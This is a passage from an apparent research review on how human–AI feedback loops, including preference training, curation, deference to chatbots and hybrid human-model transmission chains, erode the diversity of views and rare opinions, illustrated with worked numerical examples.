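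The loss of diversity came mostly from the suggestions writers were offered. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at each request had an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. A writer who rejected the first suggestion and took the third was often choosing between versions of the same idea. InstructGPT's contributions also repeated five-word phrases more often, many of them taken from the wording of the topic.

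The sentences that writers typed themselves showed no such change. Their use of five-word phrases was similar whether they wrote alone or with either model, and their key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. This is fairly encouraging because writers still typed about two thirds of each assisted essay. They were adding fresh human data to every document, and the less varied text came from the model.

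Padmakumar and He warn that they studied single interactions and that repeated use might change how people write. The essays date from March to July 2023, and both models are far behind current ones. InstructGPT had also learned from example answers before its preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. The study measured the overlap between essays and didn't check whether particular minority positions disappeared.

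The brainstorming experiments described earlier, in which ChatGPT users came up with overlapping toys, are consistent with the general finding. But they didn't test an untuned model, so they can't show how much of the overlap came from preference training. To settle that for today's models, researchers would need to repeat the essay experiment with versions of the same current model from before and after preference training.

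### Raters who disagree

So far, we have assumed that a single reward can represent everyone's preferences. On moral questions, this assumption causes much of the loss of diversity, even if the raters are perfectly representative.

Suppose 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent of raters hold the four views. Each rater compares two answers and picks the one that expresses her own view, or picks at random if neither does. When the most common view is compared with the rarest, it gets the votes of the 60 percent who hold it and half of the 38 percent who hold neither, so it wins 79 percent of the time. In the choice model above, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3. At β = 0.1, the rarest view's odds against the most common one then fall by a factor of more than half a million. The view held by 60 percent of raters ends up in almost all the answers, even though no rater was careless or prejudiced.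 Training still removes the answers with lower reward, but on a contested question these tend to be the ones that express less popular views.

Suppose instead that the same people, with the same opinions, curate. Each chooses from a huge number of answers that includes every view, and picks one that expresses their own. Two percent of the picks go to the rarest view, so the next model learns a share of 2 percent, and the same happens in every later round. The rarest view keeps its share because each person's pick enters the data separately, whereas the reward model merged everyone's preferences into one scale.

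Theoretical work on raters who disagree depends on this distinction. Zhao and colleagues treat disagreement as random variation around a shared reward, drawn independently for each output. Without fresh data, their loop still converges on the outputs with the highest average utility, much as if everyone had agreed. They average e^r, where r is a rater's score, which gives some extra weight to strong enthusiasm, but often not enough to preserve a view that few raters favor. If 2 percent of raters score the rarest view 2 points above a neutral answer and everyone else is indifferent, its average is 1.13. A bland answer that everyone scores 0.2 points above neutral averages 1.22, so the loop favors it.

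They also show that such a loop is unstable. A tiny change in the ratings can change which output remains, because even a very small advantage compounds until all the others are gone. Mixing in reference data removes the instability under the conditions they study.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reach a more hopeful result because they keep the preferences apart. In their model, one of two distinct preferences governs each pick, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With many candidates, the update is

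p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × (q × e^r1(x) / Z1 + (1 − q) × e^r2(x) / Z2),

where Z1 and Z2 are the averages of e^r1 and e^r2 over the current outputs. These averages protect the minority. As the outputs that the first group likes become rarer, Z1 falls, so each of that group's picks gives those outputs a larger proportional boost. If each group strongly prefers its own outputs and everything else falls behind, the first group's favourites end up with a share close to q. The researchers show that this outcome is also a weighted form of Nash bargaining, a standard way to define a fair compromise between parties with different amounts of influence.

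The theory guarantees a 2 percent view a place only if its supporters prefer it strongly enough. By the paper's formula, with q at 2 percent and ideal separation between the views, they would have to choose it over the rival about 98 times out of 100. People with firm moral convictions might well be that consistent, but a mild preference for one phrasing over another would not be enough.

Supporters also have to see a view before they can pick it, so the assumption of many candidates matters a great deal. Suppose each rater sees only four answers, picks one that expresses her own view if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. Four answers include the rarest view only about 8 percent of the time, so most of its supporters' picks go to other views, and its share falls from 2 to about 0.6 percent in one round. If the loop continues without fresh data, the views that started at 2 and 8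 percent both eventually disappear. For the rarest view to last, each rater would have to see roughly 50 answers or more, and even with 100 it would settle at about 1.6 percent.

Experiments by Falahati and colleagues support the same conclusion. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 set-up with two preferences for different categories and measured the entropy of the categories in the output. Entropy is zero for a single category and 0.69 for two equally common ones. When each preference governed half the picks, entropy ended at 1.10, so the generator had kept a real mix. At a split of 40 to 60, it was 0.79. But when the smaller preference governed 10, 20 or 30 percent of the picks, entropy was between 0.01 and 0.11, close to the 0.03 with only one preference. A stable mixture of two categories at 30 and 70 percent would have had an entropy of 0.61.

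More preferences helped when they were balanced. With five preferences at 20 percent each, entropy rose to 1.69 and image quality improved on a standard measure. A 20 percent share was therefore enough when no other preference was larger, but far too little against one that determined 80 percent of the picks. In a simpler test with computer-generated points, the loop also settled on a compromise when the two preferred outcomes were close together. That could be a problem for a minority position that differs from a popular one only in a detail its supporters consider essential.

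This work suggests that, by default, human raters drive the loss of diversity rather than reduce it. Adding more raters makes a pooled reward more accurate, but a model fully optimized for that reward still loses the lower-scoring answers. Raters protect a rare view only if the developer keeps their disagreement in the data and shows the raters who hold that view enough answers to choose from. Those raters must also still hold the view, which is less certain if they learned about the question from the model.

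Diversity also depends on who the raters are. Ferbach and colleagues point to a warning in the documentation of one public dataset of rated images that its raters were a small and not very diverse group, mostly from rich Western countries. Keeping each rater's choices separate can't preserve a view that none of the raters holds.

### When one model's curators affect another model

A community could try to preserve a rare view by curating its own model's output, but its choices can also affect other models, because developers often train models on text and images that other models produced. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on real data, raw output and curated output, including some from the other model. More curation raises the reward by the curators' own standards in an isolated loop, but can lower that reward when the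 two models are connected.

In their example, one model writes captions and another turns the captions into images. The curators of the captions want to move the first model in a certain direction. Their picks move it one unit that way, but also one unit along another dimension that the curators don't care about. The image model responds to both changes and feeds them back into the captions. The feedback from the second change moves the caption model one and a half units against the direction the curators wanted, which leaves them half a unit worse off than if they had done nothing.

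The example proves less than it seems to because, with the paper's numbers, one part of the feedback grows by a factor of about 1.6 on each full turn. Repeated retraining would therefore move the two models away from the balance point for which the loss is calculated. A separate simulation supports a more modest claim. It used a simple 24-dimensional statistical model and varied how strongly the two models influenced each other. When the influence was weak, more curation of the first model raised both models' scores, but when it was strong, more curation raised the first model's score and lowered the second's.

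Zhang and colleagues measured reward, not diversity, so their results don't show that connected models lose more rare views than isolated ones. But the results make it harder to predict whom curation will help. If one group of users picks answers that express the 2 percent view, and another model then trains on those answers and on answers chosen by people who dislike them, the first group can't assume that its choices will make the view more common in both models.

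## Loss when people defer to the model instead of judging for themselves

A rater who holds a rare view can keep it in the feedback, unless a chatbot has talked her out of it or she submits the chatbot's answer as her own to save time. Both are forms of deference, which can't occur in a closed loop without people because the models have no judgement to give up.

Earlier calculations held fixed how much people write and how often they express the rarest view. Deference can lower both.

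### Copying an answer and changing one's mind

Someone who copies the model's answer may still hold her own view. For example, an employee might paste a chatbot's paragraph on the four-view question into a newsletter to meet a deadline. The newsletter looks like human writing but contains model output, so it dilutes the fresh human data. If she stops using the chatbot, she will write what she thinks again.

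Someone who gives up a rare view in deference to a chatbot will go on writing the majority view even if he never uses the chatbot again, so the data lose one of their sources for the rare view.

To compare copying with changing minds, suppose that truncated sampling keeps the rarest view out of the model's answers and that people write half of each training set. In the copying case, half of all people submit the model's answer. In the other case, 5 percent of the people who still hold the view give it up each round, and nobody new adopts it. The table shows the results after twenty rounds.

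| | People who hold the view | Share of people's answers | Share of training data | Share of people's answers if everyone stops using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deference | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Copying | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Changing minds | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Both | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

When people copy the model, the view's share halves at once, from 2 to 1 percent, and then stays there. When the model changes people's minds, the share falls only to 1.9 percent in the first round, but the loss compounds, and after 20 rounds the share is 2 × 0.95^20, or about 0.7 percent.

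Deference also weakens the protection that fresh data give against the other causes of loss. In the earlier example, a mechanism removed a quarter of the view's share in every round, and a tenth of the data were fresh. The view's share settled at about 0.6 percent. If only 0.7 percent of people still hold the view, its share settles at about 0.2 percent.

Copying the model doesn't in itself favour any view. If the model gave all four views in their true proportions, people would copy the rarest one 2 percent of the time, and its expected share wouldn't change. Copying would still reduce the number of independent answers, which speeds up drift, but it does most harm when something else, such as truncation or preference optimisation, has already skewed the model.

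Some people fall in between, writing every word themselves but taking the substance from a model. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films and then writes his own article about the best movie of all time. Software that detects machine-written text would not flag the article. Writers who all rely on Google's top results have a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

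### The price of looking further

Unlike a model in training, people can choose their sources. If chatbots leave out something valuable, some people should be willing to look for it elsewhere. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates whether enough of them would.

In his model, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with fairly thick tails. In each round, each of 25 people can buy a sample from the full distribution, buy a cheaper AI sample from a version without the tails, or buy nothing. Public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. Buyers earn more the further their sample moves that curve towards the truth, so tail samples become more valuable as the tails thin out. People can't know in advance what a sample will be worth, so they estimate it from what such samples earned in the previous round, and some expect higher returns than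 others.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The final distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price.

The four-view question gives a sense of what these numbers mean. Dropping the 2 percent view and rescaling the rest produces a distance of 0.10. Dropping the 8 percent view as well produces 0.23, so a 20 percent discount did about as much damage as losing both rare views. (Peterson describes the two discounts as leaving the public 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09. His printed formula for updating people's estimates also has a reversed sign, presumably a misprint.)

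The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. By default, Peterson cuts the distribution at 0.75 standard deviations on either side of the centre. This removes more than 40 percent of it, far more than the nucleus sampling discussed earlier. He finds that a cut at two standard deviations, which removes about 5 percent, has a minimal effect. But completely losing a view held by 2 percent of people would also add little to the distance, so a minimal effect does not rule out that loss.

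When people revised their estimates faster, public knowledge stayed closer to the truth, which could offset a larger discount. The market partly corrects itself if people find out soon enough what they are missing.

Public knowledge keeps narrowing only when new generations replace old ones. Without turnover, it loses some of its tails and then stabilizes. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is to know. The AI's cut-offs then apply to this narrower range, so the next generation inherits an even narrower one. Turnover every three rounds narrowed knowledge about as much as turnover every twenty.

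A view can die out even if nobody abandons it. Suppose 5 percent of the population is replaced in each round, and the newcomers learn about the four-view question only from a chatbot that omits the rarest view. After twenty rounds, 0.7 percent of people hold that view, the same share as if 5 percent of its holders had changed their minds in each round.

In Peterson's model, buyers profit from bringing tail knowledge to the public, much as inventors profit from patents. Few people earn anything by posting an unpopular moral view, so the model may overstate how well self-interest protects such views. But many people express their convictions without expecting a reward, and the model doesn't include them.

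### Who still pays to find out

Later economic models describe how the supply of human knowledge changes when asking a machine is easier than finding out for oneself. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, considers facts that change from time to time. People can find out a fact for themselves at a cost c, or ask a model at almost no cost and risk a wrong answer. Being right is worth 1, so finding out earns 1 − c, while asking earns a, the probability that the model is right. What people write then becomes training data.

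If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask the model. The training data then fill up with copied answers, some of them out of date, and the next model is less accurate. If a is lower than 1 − c, more people find out for themselves and the model improves. The two effects balance at a = 1 − c. With c at 0.3, the model ends up right 70 percent of the time, however large or sophisticated it is, and people are on average no better off than without it.

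If 5 percent of facts change between one model and the next and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12 percent of the training text has to come from people who found the facts out for themselves. Even if no facts change, some people have to keep doing this because copying loses facts. If each copy preserves a fact with 90 percent probability, the required share is about 19 percent.

The paradox is weaker when some people can find things out more easily than others. The model helps those who would struggle to do so themselves, while the others continue to supply fresh data. In one of Le's simulations, the average payoff rose from 0.70 without the model to 0.84 with it.

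*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how relying on AI advice could reduce the general knowledge a community shares. The paper distinguishes this from knowledge of one's own circumstances. Someone who studies finance before investing her savings learns both how bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. If an AI agent recommends a suitable portfolio, she has less reason to study, and the community loses whatever she would have added to its general knowledge. She has little incentive to consider that loss, because it falls mostly on others.

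General knowledge also makes a person's own effort more productive. As it declines, people gain less from studying, so they study less and it declines further. If effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the decline continues until no general knowledge remains. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely. If AI can generate some knowledge without people, general knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero.

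The two models differ on what happens once many people have stopped finding things out for themselves. In Le's model, research takes the same effort as before, so people return to it when the chatbot gets worse. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the effort becomes less worthwhile. The second model may be closer to the truth for a rare moral view, because someone who wants to understand it needs books, teachers or a community, and these may be gone by the time she notices that the chatbot's account is incomplete.

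Neither result is a forecast. Le derived the equilibrium mathematically and simulated it, but did not test it with real users. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that complete collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives, which they didn't measure. It also questions their main assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, though their extension with AI-generated data partly relaxes this.

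There is some evidence that people are contributing less writing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. They also cite research that found people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects ChatGPT covers well. A fall in the amount of human writing makes drift worse, but these findings don't show which views went missing.

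People are also probably less likely to catch and correct a model's errors on moral questions than on factual ones. Someone who gets a wrong train time from a chatbot finds out when she misses the train. But if she asks which views exist on a moral question and gets three of the four, the answer looks complete, and she suffers no loss that would prompt her to check another source.

### Evidence counted twice

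Deference can also make people far too certain. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of the population that holds the rarest view. Each week, every person gets a noisy measurement by asking a few acquaintances. They also consult a chatbot that has learned from everyone's beliefs, including their own.

The user mistakenly treats the chatbot as an independent source. If she thinks a figure is 1 percent, the chatbot learns that belief from her, and its answer then seems to confirm it. She becomes more confident, the chatbot learns from her new confidence, and her original evidence is counted again.

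The group has N members, made up of one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 means taking a reported belief at face value, and a lower weight means discounting its stated confidence. In one trip around the loop, the AI collects evidence from N − 1 people at weight λ1 and returns it to each of them at weight λ2. The total weight of old evidence is therefore multiplied by

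(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2.

If this product is below 1, repeated evidence fades, and new measurements gradually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the weight on old evidence grows exponentially, much faster than new measurements add to the total. With 100 people, one AI and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. After five trips, the group gives its early evidence about 1,000 times the weight it deserves. Everyone becomes almost certain of a number that depends largely on the random errors in the first few measurements.

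With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The weights probably change as the group grows, so this result may not extend to a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI weights each person by 1/(N − 1), so that all of them together count as one informant, the threshold becomes λ2 > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross it.

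The theorem as printed contains a slip. Its claim that each agent fails to reach the truth above the threshold must refer to the agent's aggregate belief, which combines private measurements with what others report, and not to the private estimate, as printed. The paper defines the private estimate as the average of the agent's own measurements, which converges on the truth however much anyone trusts the AI. The paper's simulations also track the aggregate belief.

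People can come to share a false estimate without any tail loss. For example, everyone could come to believe that 0.5 percent of people hold the rarest view while 2 percent continue to hold it. Below the threshold, beliefs also converge on a single number, though it is the correct one, so the model has no outcome in which people reasonably go on disagreeing, as they do on a moral question. The model explains how a loop can create unjustified certainty. That certainty could discourage people from looking for other views, but the theorem doesn't cover this step.

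Qiu and colleagues came closer to showing tail loss in a simulation. They gave 100 copies of the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano different opinions on topics from an online debating forum. Another copy acted as a trusted authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show how much real people would trust it. Their analysis of actual ChatGPT conversations gave mixed evidence.

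The risk depends on how the loop is designed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data do better, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. These results concern accuracy, but separate local systems would also give a view common in one community a better chance of appearing in at least one system's output.

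### Faces, dots and financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether people learn a machine's bias.

In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on these judgements chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

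Inconsistent labels made the exaggeration possible. The classifier reproduced a 3-point tilt towards sadness when the researchers trained it on correct labels, but called every group sad when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt. With random labels, there was no pattern in the faces to learn, so its best strategy was to always give the more common answer. This learner bias suggests that models may exaggerate small majorities most on questions where people's answers are hard to predict.

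New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own. Others did the same with answers from people. In a third version, the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, and in a fourth, that people's answers came from an AI. Each version had 50 participants.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first judgements, in percentage points |
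|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 (not significant) |

The third column measures copying. Participants were two to three times as likely to switch to the other answer if they thought it came from an AI, even when it came from a person.

The last column is a closer measure of whether people changed their minds, because it covers only judgements they made before seeing the other answer. Participants who knew they were working with the AI gave balanced answers at first, but by the final block they chose "more sad" 61 percent of the time. Whether the answers actually came from the AI or from people had a clearer effect here than how they were labelled. The classifier's answers were more biased than people's, and Glickman and Sharot suggest that machine judgements are also less noisy, which makes their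 bias easier to learn.

In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. A separate group that worked with only this algorithm, and for longer, reached a bias of 5.0 points. People absorbed a small part of the algorithm's error and underestimated its influence. They thought an accurate algorithm had affected them more, although the two effects were equally large.

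The third experiment is the most relevant to rare outcomes. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Afterward, the share choosing white men rose from 32 to 38 percent, and the share choosing Black men, the least common choice, fell from 6.6 to 5.6 percent. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change.

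A view that lost 15 percent of its share in every round would disappear much faster than one that lost 5 percent, as in the earlier example. This assumes that the effect lasts and accumulates, but Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it does. If it fades by the next day, it is closer to copying. The experiments also tested quick judgements about faces and dots, which few people have convictions about.

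### Annotators who see the model's suggestion

Developers sometimes collect human labels by showing annotators a model's suggestion and letting them correct it. The face experiment has the same structure, and it shows why it matters whether people answer before or after they see the suggestion. A developer who recorded only the revised answers would get labels that partly reflect the earlier model, even though a person had approved every one.

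Suppose a company asks 1,000 annotators which of the four views they hold and shows each one the most common view as a suggestion. If a third of those who disagree accept the suggestion, roughly as in the face experiment, the most common view rises from 60 to 73 percent of the labels and the rarest falls from 2 to 1.3 percent. If the annotators' own views stay the same after they accept it, the next round gives the same result. If they adopt the suggested view as their own, and a third of those who still disagree do the same each round, the rarest view falls to about 0.3 percent after five rounds.

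Showing each annotator a randomly drawn suggestion, with each answer appearing at its true frequency, would remove the systematic loss. Asking annotators to answer before they see a suggestion would protect that answer, but perhaps not the next one, because participants in the face experiment carried the bias into later judgements they made before seeing a suggestion.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested how suggestions affect subjective judgments in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at a stranger's face and chose the traits that matched their first impression. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 more with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI and that they were free to ignore. When the recommendations matched gender stereotypes, people's choices became significantly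 more stereotypical than when they had judged alone, even if the recommendations came without any explanation.

Paid crowd workers have a further reason to defer, because they earn the same whether an answer takes ten seconds or ten minutes. On factual questions, the company can catch careless work by including items whose answers it knows. It can't do this for moral views. If it instead checks whether workers agree with one another, it penalises those with rare views and rewards those who submit the chatbot's answer.

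Software may detect a pasted essay by its style, but a rating is a single click and has no style to analyse. If 40 members of a 100-person panel consult the same chatbot and submit the majority view it gives them, the company has only 60 independent judgements but believes it has 100. The chance that none of them expresses the view held by 2 percent of people rises from 13 to 30 percent.

There is evidence that models can influence people's political and moral opinions as well as the answers they submit. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which writing with a language model significantly affected people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues list further studies that found such effects with AI-assisted search and chatbot conversations. They add that this influence isn't necessarily harmful or irreversible. Average opinion can also shift without a minority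 position disappearing.

### Advice that goes against the majority

Deference can restore diversity if the model offers what people tend to leave out. In the experiments by Allan and colleagues, some participants received recommendations that contradicted gender stereotypes, which effectively reversed their initial bias. People also benefited in the dot experiment, where those who worked with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own judgements from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

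So a chatbot that always mentioned the 2 percent view and explained it well might win it new supporters. But Allan and colleagues found that recommendations against a stereotype influenced people less than those that reinforced it. If the same is true of moral views, a model that favours the majority will sway people more than one that favours a minority by the same amount. Recommendations against a stereotype had more influence when they came with explanations from GPT-3.5, which is a reason for a chatbot to give the arguments for a rare view as well as mention it.

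People also defer less when they can easily check an answer. In Le's model, they can verify the AI's answer at a small cost and, if it is wrong, find out the truth themselves at a cost c. When checking costs 0.05 and c is 0.3, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. This arrangement is stable because anyone who stops checking does no better. Checking stops being worthwhile once it costs more than c × (1 − c), which is 0.21 here.

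It is harder for a user to check a list of moral views for omissions than to check a date against a source. An opinion survey or a link to the people who hold each view would help, if she thinks to look. Someone who already holds the rarest view will notice immediately that it is missing, and may be even more determined to defend it.

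## Experiments that pass work through people and models in turn

A person who notices that a chatbot has left out a view can add it, but the addition lasts only if the next person or model keeps it. Several experiments test what lasts by passing a piece of work through people and models in turn.

The simplest design is a transmission chain like those described earlier for people alone, except that models can also take turns. In a network design, participants occupy positions on a grid. Each participant sees the latest work from the neighbouring positions, picks one piece and revises it, and the revision becomes the new work at that participant's position. An iteration ends when every position has a new version.

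On a five-by-five grid, an idea needs eight iterations to get from one corner to the opposite one. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research in which sparse networks of this kind preserved variety better than densely connected ones. A popular chatbot reaches millions of people at once, so the grid experiments may understate how quickly ideas converge elsewhere.

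In every experiment below, the model stays the same throughout. Its learner bias, decoding method and any preference training can affect each of its turns, but it never trains on what people return, so losses of diversity can't compound from one model to the next. The experiments therefore test only the human step of the loop.

For comparison, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tested chains with no people in them. A short news article about library renovations was passed through 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructing the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Of the article's 26 details, an average of 8.8 remained at the end, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps. Asking the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader recovered almost nothing. In a similar test with competing political arguments, the strong ones survived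 while weaker but valid ones disappeared. People found the final texts more credible than the originals, but less balanced.

The instruction explains part of this loss, because it invited the model to drop whatever seemed unimportant.

### Stories about a lost key

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, compared three 5×5 grids over 25 iterations. One grid contained only people, one only GPT-4o, and one a mix of both. 879 people took part, each once. Every position started with the same story, in which John can't find his front-door key and then hears his cat playing with it inside. Participants picked a neighbour's story and added their own details and ideas.

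The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped. Averaged over the experiment, diversity was 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.86 for the mixed network and 0.82 for people. But GPT-4o's diversity fell by 0.034 over the iterations, while the mixed network's rose by 0.098 and ended the highest of the three.

GPT-4o soon dropped John and his key from its stories, which converged on dreams and outer space. People kept the original characters and objects to the end. In the mixed network, the model added new material and people preserved some of the old. Shiiku and colleagues think this is why diversity grew.

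A mixture of stories by people and a model can also score higher on diversity without anyone becoming more inventive. Suppose the average similarity is 0.20 between two stories by people, 0.15 between two by the model, and 0.05 between one of each. If diversity is one minus average similarity, people alone would score 0.80 and the model alone 0.85. An equal mix would score about 0.89, because half of all pairs would combine a person's story with the model's. This is probably only part of the explanation, since people in the mixed network also took up some of the model's vocabulary.

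The paper describes the mix as equal, but its totals imply 254 contributions from people and 371 from GPT-4o, or about 41 percent from people. The totals also suggest that there was only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Drift can occur on this grid because it holds only 25 stories at a time, and any story that no neighbour picks disappears. The habits of both people and models also matter, as do people's preferences when they choose a story. The experiment provides little evidence about lasting deference, because nobody took a second turn. Every position began with the same story, so the experiment measures how much new variety appears and can't show whether a rare item survives.

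### A hidden word

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. After ten guesses, another player took over and received the best guess so far as a hint. Each game lasted 100 guesses. The table shows how many of those guesses were different words, and the average of the best scores from each round.

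| Players | Different words among the guesses | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 29% | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 37% | 65 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 37% | 73 |
| People and Gemini | 58% | 88 |

Combining models from two companies improved the score but didn't add variety beyond what Gemini alone produced. This supports the earlier suspicion that asking five chatbots gives fewer than five independent chances to find a rare view.

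People who played a whole game alone reached 86 percent, but they had the advantage of remembering their own earlier guesses. A new player knew only the hint and could easily repeat words others had tried.

The same Gemini model guessed more varied words when people were in the game. Without them, it nearly always stayed close to the hint, even when the hint had a low score. People were more willing to abandon a bad hint and try something unrelated, which gave Gemini a new starting point. Raising its temperature as high as 1.1 increased variety only modestly, so its default sampling was probably not the main reason for the narrow search.

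The game's rules exclude several other causes of lost diversity. A fixed formula chose which guess to pass on, so people's tastes didn't affect the choice. Players also had little reason to defer to an AI, because the researchers didn't mention that one might be playing and everyone could check a guess by its score. But the game had one right answer, and guesses become less varied as players get close to it.

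### Eight rounds on red meat

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the same kind of grid to study opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The grid started with a slight majority on one side, for example 14 statements that said yes and 11 that said no. Participants picked the statement the group would most likely agree with, then revised it to reflect the group's views more accurately.

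Another language model labelled each revised statement 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or both). The researchers measured polarisation by the variance of these labels, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.99 for a 14–11 split between yes and no. They also calculated how strongly each participant's label correlated with their neighbours' labels.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation with neighbours |
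|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok-4-Fast | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

In the mixed network, negative statements began with over 40 percent of the grid and disappeared within eight rounds. If none remained at the end, a score of 0.20 means an 18–7 split between positive and neutral statements, with either one in the majority.

The evidence for this is weak, though the result looks alarming for a view that starts at 2 percent. The researchers ran the people-only and mixed networks only once each, and they call the results preliminary. The confidence interval for the 21 Grok-only runs implies that individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so single results of 0.20 and 0.45 could easily come from the same distribution.

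The instructions also encouraged convergence. When Gaubert and colleagues told Grok-4-Fast to give its own opinion instead of the group's, final polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57. They didn't try this with people. Someone who follows the original instruction will pass on what her neighbours think, even if she firmly holds the rarest view. The experiment therefore allows drift and learner bias but removes the main reason people would keep a rare view in circulation.

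Participants didn't know which statements came from Grok, which mostly rules out deference to machines as such. The question is also partly factual, so some participants may have dropped the negative answer because they thought it was wrong.

### One person among six stages

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which human contributions to a story persist. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. In some chains, a different person handled each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo handled them all. In the rest, people had one role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and the model had the others. After exclusions, the data covered 333 people and 427 versions of stories.

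Diversity here means how much a story's meaning differed from that of other stories written for the same prompt under the same conditions. Across drafts and revisions, it averaged 0.53 in the all-human chains and 0.19 in the all-AI chains. However, raters gave the AI stories 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.4.

| Role of people in an otherwise AI chain | Human turns per chain | Diversity of the final story |
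|---|---|---|
| Revise | 2 | 0.40 |
| Plan | 1 | 0.36 |
| Write | 1 | 0.28 |
| Review | 2 | 0.21 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the top figure to the reviewers, but the rest of the text makes clear that it belongs to the revisers.)

Human reviewers restored almost no variety. At every stage, the diversity of the chains they reviewed was statistically indistinguishable from that of the all-AI chains. Unlike someone who picks between answers, a reviewer could suggest anything, including an idea the model had never produced. But GPT-4 Turbo made the revisions, and they mostly didn't follow the reviewers' advice. If the same happens with moral questions, a user who points out that an essay omits the rarest view may get a better-worded essay that still omits it.

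Planners had much more influence with a single turn. Drafts based on their plans were about as diverse as drafts people wrote from the model's plans. Two rounds of AI review and revision then lowered diversity by 0.04 in the chains with human plans and by 0.08 in those with human drafts. Li and colleagues observed that the model kept most elements of a human plan while changing the wording. A person's view therefore probably survives better as part of the plan than as a sentence in the draft.

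The writers may also have had less to contribute because they started from an AI plan. Their drafts had a diversity of about 0.35, well below the average for the all-human chains. This resembles the narrowing in the brainstorming experiments, except that here the model supplied only the plan.

Revisers raised diversity by 0.23 between the draft and the final version, and no model could undo their last changes. They had two turns per chain, which makes the comparison with planners and writers uneven. But reviewers also had two turns and had almost no effect on diversity, so the number of turns can't explain the whole difference. The gap between revisers and planners was not statistically significant.

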